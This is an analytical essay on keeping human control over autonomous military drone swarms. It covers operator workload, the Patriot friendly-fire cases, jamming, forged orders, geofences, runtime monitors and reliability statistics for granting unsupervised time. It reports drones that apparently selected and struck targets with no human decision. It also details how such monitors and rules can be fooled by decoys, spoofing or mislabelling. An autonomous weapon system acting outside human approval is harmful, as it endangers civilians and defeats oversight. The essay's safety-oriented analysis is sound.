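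That same day, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, the commander launched a mission at 13:31 and got no position data back from the vehicles. Almost at once, quadcopters of one older model began to fall from the sky. Teammates were asking for a recall, but the commander could not issue one until the data came back, and began recalling the vehicles at 13:37. The commander knew what was wrong and what to do, so the delay was entirely in delivering the order. A measure of workload does not capture that kind of delay.

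The findings also call for caution because the study had just two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system and had worked on it for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model. The description of one person in command also leaves out the colleagues who watched for accidents, swapped batteries, ran the software that relayed orders and told the commander what to do next. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the vehicles. It handed out real and simulated ones alike, and picking a real drone by mistake could have endangered the people in the launch area. Commanding a hundred vehicles therefore depended on being able to leave most choices to the software.

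*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of building inspection, found a much lower limit. Six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a three-dimensional map. They kept good awareness of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more they began to wait for alerts and react to them. The two results are consistent if the OFFSET commanders also left most vehicles unwatched until something needed attention. In that case, one person's supervision of a hundred drones is only as reliable as the alerts, and a drone that has selected the wrong target with high confidence does not trigger one.

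### When the swarm changes size

The number of drones can change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects the operator in a study posted in April 2026. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm with drones in four colours. One drone vanished between two and four seconds in, and at the end of the clip participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen of them saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by 4 to 16.

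After small increases in swarm size, people mostly rated their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had been that size all along. After small decreases, they mostly rated it the same or higher, as though the effort of tracking the larger swarm had not yet worn off. With changes of eight or more, this difference in workload faded, and accuracy began to fall after the swarm grew and rise after it shrank.

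Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests and rely mostly on the pattern of averages, so their findings are tentative and need follow-up. Spotting colours for seven seconds is also very different from commanding a mission. If the pattern holds, a commander should not expect the operator to feel relief as soon as a few drones are lost. Adding reinforcements a few at a time would also be better than putting a dozen new drones on her screen in the seconds before she has to approve a strike.

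### Long watches and ready answers

Too little work also causes trouble. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot missile-defence system, considers people very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general who asked for his laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has lost track of events takes longer to notice a problem and regain control. In the ambulance example, if boredom increases the time to notice from 15 seconds to 45, the delay uses up the spare half-minute.

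Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence points against it. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the system did not flag it. She can make these mistakes even when she responds quickly. If the software has labelled an ambulance a military vehicle, she may see a military vehicle in the blurred image, agree within five seconds and never use her veto. Training only partly protects against this bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interface design can contribute to it even in highly trained users such as pilots.

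Shorter watches and more varied work help an operator who has stopped paying attention. An operator who is alert but trusts the software's label needs evidence from another source, such as a second camera angle or a map of hospitals, because being more alert would not change her answer.

Research in Ukraine suggests that much depends on the operator's working conditions. Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop?* (2026) summarises twelve long interviews that Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau conducted with drone operators in active combat. Most of the operators' work was maintenance, repair and coordination, on a changing mixture of state, commercial and donated equipment. The whole system worked worse when the operators were exhausted and became reliable again after they rotated out and recovered. They were not swarm operators, and twelve interviews are not enough to measure the size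 of the effect. But an exhausted operator is unlikely to notice or understand a mistake any faster when she is supervising forty drones.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reaches a similar conclusion from a review of research mostly on civil disasters. To oversee a machine, a person needs the power to change what it does, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A supervisor who lacks these is mainly there to take the blame. So a rule that requires a human at the controls achieves little unless it also covers how long the operator's shift lasts, what she can see and whether she may call off an attack without asking anyone.

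### The Patriot shootings of 2003

All of these factors were present during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot was killed on 2 April. By Hawley's count, these were two of only 11 Patriot engagements.

The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence what it does. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army's original guidance was to leave automatic mode off. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles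 arrive too fast for a person to direct each step, and the apparent success made the Army confident in it. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, with no effect.

The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a weapon coming at them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Hawley gives no figure in seconds for their decision, but he takes the general's "one minute of panic" to describe Patriot crews scrambling to work out what was going on.

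Commanders then tried to add a pause. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, the tactical director ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare to fire. The order ended the pause, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired. The reported ballistic missile was a false track caused by radar interference, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

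An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The crew could have delivered an abort quickly, but they had no reason to, since their system still classified the target as a missile. They would have needed another source of information to take the second look that commanders wanted.

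The board also criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and left little room for critical thinking. Hawley agrees, and attributes both the misplaced trust and the inadequate training to the Army's failure to accept that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of policy. Officials had told him for years that the Patriot was under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined that requirement, and a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

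The Army later added more oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and similar incidents still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

A swarm could easily repeat the mistake of 2 April. If a commander gives the order "ready" to mean "prepare", but the command sets forty drones to attack when able, one order could start forty attacks. Designers can prevent this by giving each command a single effect and by showing, next to its button, what pressing it will make the drones do.

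### The argument from speed

If people are slow, easily bored and inclined to agree with the machine, it may seem better to do without them. The usual military argument for this is that enemies will field swarms that attack without waiting for a human, and a side that waits will lose to them, so the swarm must run unsupervised.

Some enemies plausibly won't pause, and a commander would be foolish to rely on their restraint. But enemies have their own reasons to keep people involved. A swarm that attacks without review can waste its drones on decoys or hit its own side, as the Patriot did. The reports from Ukraine, where both sides have strong incentives to hurry, mostly describe a person confirming the target. Predicting that enemies won't pause can also help make it true. *Meaning-less Human Control* describes the demand for faster reactions in air defence as close to a self-fulfilling prophecy,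 because the belief that speed is necessary leads to automation, and each more automated weapon gives others a reason to speed up.

Whether pausing for an operator's review loses the fight depends on what the swarm is doing in the meantime. If one drone finds a missile launcher while the armed drones are three kilometres away, flying towards it at 20 metres a second, they need 150 seconds to get there. An operator can spend 60 seconds reviewing the target while they fly without delaying the attack. If an enemy drone is 300 metres away and closing at 50 metres a second, it arrives in six seconds, and a pause probably loses the fight. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that defence against a mass of incoming missiles needs a high degree of automation, and warns that crews can also hold such a system back too much. Speed is therefore a strong argument for letting a swarm act without review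 in last-second defence, but a weak one when the swarm searches for targets and then flies to them.

The pause can be a bigger problem when the swarm proposes many targets. If it proposes 40 and each review takes 45 seconds, one operator needs half an hour, by which time many of the targets will have moved. Five reviewers would need six minutes. The delay is a better reason to train more reviewers, or to have the swarm propose fewer targets, than to remove review altogether. An army that is short of people may not find this convincing, because it bought the swarm to reduce the number it needs.

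Even where both claims are true, the whole mission need not go unsupervised. The case for keeping a tether is that the drones can search, navigate and avoid collisions alone and still need a live link to a person before they use force. The tether's great weakness is that an enemy can then disarm the swarm by jamming the link. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

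Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what happens if the weapon holds fire. If a Patriot holds fire, a missile may reach the people the system is protecting, whereas a swarm that breaks off its search for a radar vehicle loses one attack and can try again. In the earlier example of a swarm that was right about 98% of its targets, calling off the attack was clearly better than attacking without review. A tether makes good sense for that kind of mission, but much less for defending a base against a salvo.

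Others reply that people do not have to control the swarm in flight, because they can control it before launch by choosing its targets, area and software. Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) was an early paper on why human control of military swarms is hard to ensure. *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, covers human control more broadly and places human decisions at many levels, from national policy and planning down to the person at the weapon.

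The Patriot's history supports that view. Its crews could not undo the decision to give it an automatic mode designed for a different kind of war, nor could they add points at which to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once a weapon is in service, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". The group wants certification to reveal the important design choices before the government awards a contract. Hawley adds that the Pentagon tends to do its serious testing near the end of development, when little money or time is left to change anything.

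But people can only control in advance what they foresee. Nobody had planned for radar interference creating a false missile track while a friendly aircraft was nearby. A swarm's behavior is harder to predict than a Patriot battery's, because twenty drones may not fly as ten did on the same settings. An operator monitoring the flight can respond to a surprise if she can see it and has time to act.

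Whether an operator can prevent harm depends on how quickly a mistake would cause it. If that would take six seconds, only decisions made before launch can prevent the harm, so the operator's veto is not a safeguard. If it would take 90 seconds, a rested, trained and properly informed operator can stop a mistake that no planner foresaw. A commander who leaves the operator out of such a mission to save time loses that protection and may not save any time.

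## Conditions that should end or narrow unsupervised operation

Ten minutes of unsupervised operation by the same swarm is riskier over a town than over open sea. At 15 metres a second, the drones cover nine kilometres in that time. They may pass a few ships at sea, but over a town they pass thousands of people, and a crash or a misidentified vehicle is much more likely to kill someone. A time limit also lets the swarm keep operating if fog arrives after two minutes, even if the limit was based only on test flights in clear air.

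A commander can deal with this by attaching conditions to the time limit. A swarm's operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which tests have shown that it works and in which it may act unsupervised. The envelope might require wind below 10 metres a second, visibility of at least two kilometres, at least 14 drones in contact with one another and a position inside a marked area. Permission ends as soon as the time runs out or a condition fails.

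The tests have to cover combinations of conditions. If testers flew 20 drones in strong wind and 14 in calm air, they have not shown that 14 drones can cope with strong wind, even though the test record includes both a swarm of 14 and strong wind.

The limits on unsupervised operation also depend on the task. Fog may make the swarm's vehicle labels too unreliable to use while the drones can still navigate and keep a safe distance from each other. The swarm should then be allowed to keep flying but not to propose targets. Most conditions should narrow what the swarm may do before they end the mission.

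### Losing contact

A lost or jammed link leaves the swarm with only its preloaded instructions. This condition is the easiest to detect, because each drone can time how long it has gone without a message. The cause is harder to identify, because a jammer, a hill and a destroyed ground station can all stop messages from arriving.

A link can work while no one is watching. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, treat an operator's fatigue or distraction as a loss of the operator, like a failed ground station. An automatic signal from the ground would continue while the operator slept, so the drones' timers should restart only when a person does something, such as confirming a check.

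Zhou and Hunt propose that drones under central control should start coordinating among themselves when central control becomes too costly or dangerous, and return to it later. Their triggers include a group that terrain has split, radio signals that would reveal its position, and suspected forged orders. Each drone or local group compares two costs:

central control = running cost + weighted penalties for delay, threats and other stresses

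self-organisation = loss from less efficient local rules + cost of reconciling information afterwards

Suppose central control has a penalty of 10 points plus 2 for each second of delay, and self-organisation has a penalty of 20. The penalties are equal at a delay of five seconds. If the drones switched at that point, they would keep changing modes whenever the delay varied between four and six seconds. Zhou and Hunt therefore use two thresholds. With a margin of five points each way, the drones start organising themselves when the delay exceeds 7.5 seconds and return to central control when it falls below 2.5.

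This rule is a proposal. In Zhou and Hunt's proof of concept, the trigger is an overloaded central planner for warehouse-type robots, which is weak evidence about jamming. The rule also covers only how the drones coordinate, so an armed swarm needs a separate rule for whether they may still attack.

### Unfamiliar surroundings and enemy tricks

A swarm's test record is a poor guide to its performance in weather, terrain or traffic unlike those in the tests. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes recognition software for drones, describes trials at −18 °C in Karlskoga. It says that heavy fog and low-contrast terrain were difficult for the company's detection models, and that camouflage or new types of target will degrade the models' performance over time.

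Drones can measure wind and temperature and estimate visibility, so they can detect when the weather exceeds their operating limits. An unfamiliar vehicle is harder to detect, because recognition software may give it a familiar label with high confidence. This may have happened to the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial. The swarm should stop proposing targets when the weather exceeds those limits, and a person should look at any object outside the tested types.

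Retraining can let the software work in more kinds of surroundings. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) reports that new sensor data can adapt a Scaleout model from desert to city within a day. That is useful to an army on the move, but the earlier test results apply to the model as it was before retraining. A software update should therefore count as a changed condition, just like a change of terrain.

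Deception is harder to detect than bad weather because the enemy designs it to look normal. It can take the form of decoys, false navigation signals or forged orders. Scaleout's software estimates a target's distance from a single camera, using the known size of that type of vehicle:

distance = focal length × real length / length in the image

A half-size decoy 500 metres away takes up as much of the image as a real vehicle at 1,000 metres, so software using this formula would place the decoy 500 metres too far away. If the edge of the permitted area lies between the two distances, the software could put the decoy on the wrong side of it.

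A second drone looking from another angle could expose the error, because the two lines of sight would cross at the true position. More generally, the drones should compare sources that the enemy would have to deceive separately, such as a camera and a heat sensor, or satellite navigation and landmarks. When the sources disagree, the drones should lock their weapons and report the disagreement.

### Losses, bystanders and changes of task

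Losing too many drones can change how the rest of the swarm behaves. In Verdoucq and colleagues' flocking experiments, groups of ten and twenty needed different settings, so a swarm that has lost half its drones may be flying with the wrong settings. Each drone can count the neighbours whose signals it receives, but the count doesn't show whether the missing drones have crashed or are behind a ridge. In either case, the remaining group should cover a smaller area and perform only tasks that testers have seen a group of that size perform.

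A split can also lead the swarm to make more strikes than the commander allowed. If the limit is two and the swarm breaks into halves that cannot communicate, each half may make two strikes, for a total of four. It is safer to assign each permission to a particular drone before launch, so that the permission is lost if the drone is.

Civilians or friendly forces near a target can make a strike unacceptable even when the software has identified the target correctly. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe artificial intelligence chose the drone's final target. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that the investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, and that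 the drone missed the propane tanks its makers had trained it to recognise. If the investigators are right, nobody could have called off the drone, even if the danger to people nearby was obvious.

Cameras can find people in the open but not inside buildings. Friendly soldiers could carry radio beacons, but the enemy might detect those too. Militär Debatt's *Visuell signalering till drönare* (2026) describes how a drone found a Ukrainian soldier with five gunshot wounds in a wood in June 2024. He didn't know which side it belonged to, but he showed it his tourniquet, pointed to his watch and held his military identity card up to the camera. The operator understood, and a combat vehicle collected the soldier. An unsupervised drone would have recognized those gestures only if its designers had anticipated them. The swarm should operate as if people are present near homes and friendly positions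 unless a person with better information has ruled that out.

The mission may change, for instance because friendly troops have advanced into the search area. The drones can't detect this, so someone has to tell them, and the commander has to set an expiry time in case nobody can.

A swarm can also change its own task. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues designed CAIRN, a system for search-and-rescue drones that changes its plan as it finds clues. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, give the example of a missing girl's red hat floating in a lake. Suppose CAIRN has given a 40% probability that searching the trails is the best plan, 30% to the waterways and 30% to everything else. It rates the strength of a clue from its relevance and from its confidence in what it has found.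 If the hat scores 0.7, the system multiplies the waterways' share by 1.7 and rescales the total to 100%:

waterways = 0.30 × 1.7 / (0.30 × 1.7 + 0.70) = 42%

The trails drop to 33%, so finding one hat can send the swarm to the lake. A rescuer wants this, but an enemy could plant a hat. Scaleout's ranking raises a similar problem for an armed drone, because it can redirect the drone without an operator when a higher-priority target comes into view. If a commander has approved an attack on a radar vehicle, switching to a command vehicle with a higher score should require a new approval.

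Unsupervised operation should always end when the swarm moves from searching to using force, unless a person has approved that particular attack. The swarm can detect this moment reliably because no weapon can fire until the software unlocks it. RBC-Ukraine describes a British trial in Wales in which two of eight quadcopters scouted ahead while the rest tracked a simulated armoured column. The swarm carried out its simulated bombing only after an operator gave permission. By contrast, Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported Ukrainian test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck with no human decision. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

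A person's approval of a target should also lapse when the drone loses sight of it. When Scaleout's drone loses its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit if it detects the target again with enough confidence. By then, a similar vehicle that the person never approved may be there.

### Fences, monitors and calls for help

A geofence is a boundary that a drone's own software prevents it from crossing. The operator in the earlier example needed a margin of 3.6 kilometres because the whole swarm had to settle after each command. A drone that stops by itself at 15 metres a second needs about 55 metres: 7.5 for a half-second reaction time, 37.5 to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and perhaps 10 for position error. A winged drone cannot stop, so it needs room to turn.

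If a drone brakes at the fence while others are still flying towards it, it may cross the fence to avoid a collision. Designers have to decide whether avoiding collisions or staying inside the fence takes priority, and test that choice with the whole swarm. The fence is also only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position. If false navigation signals shift that estimate by 300 metres, the fence shifts by the same distance. The software should move the fence inwards as the position estimate becomes less certain.

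A monitor is separate software that checks behaviour against fixed rules. One rule could keep a weapon locked unless the operator has approved the target in the last three minutes and the drone has kept it in view since the approval. The monitor starts in a "locked" state and moves to "approved" when a valid approval arrives. It returns to "locked" if the drone loses sight of the target or leaves its area, or if the three minutes run out. Engineers can check every path through a small monitor, even when the program that recognises vehicles is too complicated for anyone to check fully.

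*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses formal rules to restrict plans before robots carry them out. The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "put out the fire before rescuing the injured". Software turns the rules into a diagram of permitted sequences, and a language model fills in the steps. In one simulated rescue mission at a chemical plant, with 40 robots, one operator and 41 tasks, the plans obeyed all the ordering rules. In comparison tests the system completed 96% of tasks, against 76% for the best rival. A trial with real robots gave similar results.

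The experiment shows that formal rules can keep the steps of a complicated plan in order, but it is poor evidence for allowing long unsupervised intervals. The operator made 140 inputs in an 11-minute mission, about one every five seconds. Many of these inputs identified or verified what the robots had seen. Rules about the order of steps cannot supply that information, so if the software labels an ambulance as a missile launcher, an attack on it can satisfy every rule in the monitor.

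Another safeguard is to have the swarm call the operator when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. In CAIRN, a drone that finds a clue can ignore it, change its own plan, ask the swarm for help or leave the decision to a person. Cleland-Huang and colleagues show why this is needed. They told a language model that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bicycle, then asked twice whether a damaged blue one was relevant. It answered yes once and no once. Their paper covers the safeguards' design, a simulation and integration on real drones, all for search and rescue, where nobody is trying to fool the system.

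CAIRN also uses a language model to list safety concerns about a plan. In one example, it detects that the route enters prohibited airspace and requests a person's approval for the flight. If the model misses a concern, the operator may never learn of it. The drones should not depend on a language model to detect problems that a simple comparison with a map can detect.

A threshold is useful only if the score behind it is accurate. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed an identification probability of 89% and the drone then fired automatically. Suppose labels with a score of 85% or more are right 95 times in 100 in clear air but only 70 times in fog. The same threshold would let through six times as many mistakes in fog. Raising the threshold sends more objects to the operator,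 who can review at most 80 an hour at 45 seconds each.

Once the drones reach a limit, they need a fallback behaviour, and none is safe everywhere. Returning home may lead the enemy to the operator, and landing may give the enemy a working drone. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Raptor, an attack drone from the Danish company Nordic Wing, destroys itself in the air if it cannot acquire its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio link for a long time. This makes sense over a battlefield, but over a town the debris may hit someone. The fallback should depend on where the drone is, and testers need to try it in the conditions that would trigger it, such as high wind with a nearly empty battery.

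### The map in the Swedish trial

The Swedish strike drone flight that made news in September 2026 took place in January. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), BAE Systems' ALMA drone, running Scaleout's software, flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot with a continuous connection stood by but did not intervene.

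The drone therefore chose its target alone, although a person could have stepped in. The trial is good evidence that a small drone can detect, rank and strike a target without help, but much weaker evidence about what happens when help is impossible. InternetUA also notes that BAE's press release on the event did not mention the strike. Scaleout's account of its trials in Karlskoga names a different aircraft and different target vehicles, so it may describe another flight.

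The human-drawn map that Amir mentions could confine the search to a chosen area. This would rule out a mistaken attack on a vehicle ten kilometres away, provided that the drone knows where it is and its software enforces the boundary. InternetUA gives no details of how the software would have done so.

Even perfect enforcement of a map's boundary does not ensure that everything inside is safe to attack. On a test range, the organisers presumably knew about every vehicle and could keep people away, so almost any choice the drone made would have been acceptable. If someone drew the same boundary around a village road, an ambulance could enter it a minute after launch.

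### When the enemy jams the link

An enemy with a jammer can defeat a swarm that returns to base whenever it loses contact, but a swarm that carries on as before may attack when nobody can correct it. JATEC's *19th NATO Innovation Challenge Explores Persistent Airfield Denial* reports that entrants proposed different balances between the operator's direction and autonomous behaviour, particularly for unreliable communications. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* describes a half-kilogram Swedish interceptor as autonomous by default, with an optional data link. That is easier to justify for a weapon that attacks other drones in the air than for one that looks for vehicles on roads.

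With separate permissions for flying, searching and attacking, a swarm that loses contact can keep searching without being allowed to attack. Suppose a jammer covers a circle two kilometres in radius. At 15 metres a second, a swarm needs at most about four and a half minutes to cross it. If the drones must turn back after one minute without contact, the jammer stops the mission. If they may search for six minutes with their weapons locked, they can reach the other side with pictures of what they found, and the operator can then approve an attack, later than without the jamming.

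This does not work if the jammer is beside the target, where a sensible enemy would put it. The drones may find the radar vehicle, but jamming prevents anyone from approving a strike while they are near it. If the operator has already seen the vehicle, she could approve the attack before the drones enter the jammed area. The approval would cover that vehicle, at that place, for three minutes, and only while a drone kept it in view. It would allow a short final approach but not a search for new targets.

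If the commander has not seen the vehicle, she has to give up this attack or deal with the jammer first. The enemy will win some of these encounters, which is easier to accept in a search than in missile defence.

Losing contact should never widen what the swarm may do. Otherwise, jamming or a broken antenna could unlock weapons without the commander's permission. Deliberately switching off a link that would reveal the swarm's position can be justified, but the same rule applies, so the drones should then fly with their weapons locked or under an approval as narrow as the one for the radar vehicle.

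### When the swarm doubts its orders

An enemy who can imitate the operator could send a swarm home or direct it at the wrong target. Zhou and Hunt suggest that drones should detect anomalous orders, reject the central node if they suspect it is compromised, and fall back on agreement among themselves. But a real recall may also look anomalous, because it arrives suddenly, contradicts the mission plan and may come from a backup transmitter. A swarm that is good at rejecting anomalous orders could therefore ignore a recall that would prevent a disaster.

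The two mistakes do not cost the same. Suppose obeying a forged recall wastes a mission worth 100 points, while ignoring a genuine one leads to a wrong strike worth 10,000. If *p* is the probability that the recall is genuine, the swarm should obey when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100,

which means whenever *p* is above about 1%. Even a recall that is 98% likely to be a forgery deserves obedience. An order to attack is the reverse, because obeying a forged one may kill people while ignoring a genuine one usually loses only an opportunity. Orders that restrict the swarm should therefore need much less proof than orders that give it more freedom.

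An enemy who learns that the swarm obeys any recall it receives will send false ones repeatedly. Digital signatures let the drones reject most of these, because only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Including a number that increases with each message lets the drones also reject old recalls that the enemy has recorded and sent again. Signatures fail if the enemy captures the ground station with its key, and interference can damage a genuine message so that its signature no longer matches.

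If the drones received a recall order they could not verify, they could lock their weapons at once, move away from people and wait two minutes for confirmation. If confirmation came, they would return. Otherwise they could resume the search, but their weapons would stay locked until they received a properly signed order. A forged recall could still prevent the attack, but it would not end the search. A genuine recall would stop the shooting even if its signature was damaged.

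Each drone should be able to lock its weapon without a vote by the swarm. A vote protects against one drone with a faulty receiver, but it is dangerous when only three drones in twenty have received the recall, because the other seventeen could outvote them. Those three should relay the signed message so that the others can verify it themselves.

A second channel would help when radio fails. In *Visuell signalering till drönare*, the Swedish warrant officer Daniel Löwenhamn proposes that ground troops signal to drones with an updated version of NATO's signal panels, which drones can see from the air. He does not propose using the panels to recall armed swarms. For that use, the drones' software would have to recognise the panels without an operator. An enemy could also copy them, so a panel should be able to stop an attack but not start one.

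### One mission, condition by condition

Suppose 20 quadcopters, four of them armed, spend 40 minutes searching farmland for a radar vehicle. A village lies outside the eastern boundary, and the operator checks the swarm every 12 minutes and approves each strike. The figures in the table are invented, and a real unit would use figures from its own tests. If several conditions occur together, the strictest limit applies, and a weapon lock overrides every permission.

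| Condition | Detection | Permitted action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost for 30 seconds | Each drone times the gap since the last valid message | Search for six minutes with weapons locked, unless an earlier approval still covers one target in view | Fly by an indirect route to a landing site away from the operator |
| Wind above 10 m/s or visibility below 2 km | Onboard wind estimate and cameras | Search with wider spacing and send images, but propose no targets | Land in a field chosen before launch |
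| Object unlike the tested targets | Low score, or drones disagree about the label | Photograph it from a distance and call the operator | Leave it alone and resume the search |
| Suspected deception | Satellite position and landmarks differ by more than 50 metres, or an order has an invalid signature | Lock weapons and move west, away from the village | Land if the disagreement lasts two minutes |
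| Fewer than 14 drones in contact | Each drone counts the members it hears from, directly or through others | Search a smaller area; strike permissions stay with the four armed drones | Gather at a set point, then return after five minutes |
| Civilians or friendly troops within 200 metres of the target | Cameras, reported troop positions and the operator's own information | Watch the target but do not attack | Cancel the approval and pull back |
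| Mission changed | New signed order, expiry of the old one, or a different type of target at the top of the ranking | Hold at a distance with weapons locked and ask the operator | Resume the original search after two minutes if its order is still valid; otherwise return |
| Search turns into attack | A drone requests permission to unlock its weapon | Track the target during review; one drone attacks if the operator approves | Lock the weapon and climb away if the drone loses sight of the target or three minutes pass |

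## How permission should grow or shrink with evidence

A unit learns more about its swarm with every mission, so the time it lets the swarm act without human intervention may be right on the first day but too short or too long a year later. A commander who adjusts that time needs to know how much they can conclude from the mission record.

### What a clean record is worth

A swarm that has flown 60 hours without a serious failure may be reliable, or it may have been lucky. If it has λ failures an hour at a constant rate, its chance of flying *n* hours without one is e^(−λn). That chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, which gives

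upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / n.

This is a 95% bound, because a swarm with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of running *n* hours without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The swarm in the 12-minute example had 0.05 serious failures an hour. To show that its rate is no higher than that, testers need 3 / 0.05 = 60 hours without a serious failure. To leave it alone for an eight-hour mission at the same 1% risk, they need to show a rate below about 0.00126 an hour, which takes about 2,400 hours without a serious failure. These figures are illustrative, and no army has adopted them as a standard.

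In both cases the record is 300 times as long as the interval it supports, so each hour without a failure supports about 12 more seconds without human intervention. Driverless cars also need a long record to show that they are safe. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years, without killing anyone, to show that they cause no more than about one death in 100 million miles. Strigini concludes that assessors must also use what they know before the driving starts, and that even then showing safety may be very hard. For a swarm, this prior knowledge could include an engineer's proof that the weapon stays locked without an approval.

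One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n. If it happens in the sixtieth hour, the permitted interval falls from 12 minutes to under 8, and the swarm needs 95 hours in total before the interval returns to 12 minutes.

After repairing a fault, engineers may want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and to assume that the repair changed nothing. With the figures used here, which method is more conservative depends on when the failure occurs. If the count restarts, the swarm needs 60 more hours whenever the failure occurs. If the count continues, it needs 85 more hours after a failure in the tenth hour, but only 45 after a failure in the fiftieth. A cautious certifier would require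 the longer of the two periods.

A good swarm can also fail the test. One with only 0.01 failures an hour has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 60 hours, so it makes sense to let testers extend the test to 95 hours after a single failure instead of rejecting the swarm. But the extension also helps bad swarms. A swarm with 0.05 failures an hour has a 5% chance of passing the 60-hour test, and almost 8% with the extension. If an army keeps extending the test until the swarm passes, it becomes more likely to approve a bad one, so it needs to fix the rules for extensions beforehand.

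### Which hours count

Fifty drones that fly together for 72 minutes log 60 drone-hours, but a contractor who counts these as the 60 hours in the example overstates the evidence. For faults that strike drones separately, such as a worn motor, the flight contains 50 separate trials. It shows that each drone has at most 0.05 such failures an hour, so a swarm of 50 could have up to 2.5 an hour. A fault that all the drones share, such as an error in the map, would make them fail together, so the flight is a single trial for faults of that kind.

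Sixty flights over the same field in the same weather have a similar weakness. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independent tests can make an assessor far too optimistic. More surprisingly, it also shows that further tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Before testing, an assessor sees a 90% chance that the swarm is good, failing 0.01 times an hour, and that the tests are varied enough to reveal those failures. The assessor sees a 10% chance that the swarm is bad but the tests are so easy that it never fails them. After 60 hours without a failure, the chance that the swarm is bad and the tests too easy rises to 17%, and after 240 hours to 55%. Even a good swarm should have failed two or three times in 240 hours of proper testing,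 so a perfect record suggests that the tests were too easy. A few failures would at least show that the tests can produce them, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that some failures in a record can allow confidence in a low failure rate to grow.

It helps to count failure-free hours separately for each kind of condition. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing software that learns from data, estimates a separate probability of failure for each situation. Suppose a swarm has 60 failure-free hours, with 50 in calm air, nine in strong wind and one under jamming. If each hour allows 12 seconds without human intervention, the swarm could act alone for ten minutes in calm air, a little under two minutes in strong wind and 12 seconds under jamming. A single total would allow 12 minutes in each condition.

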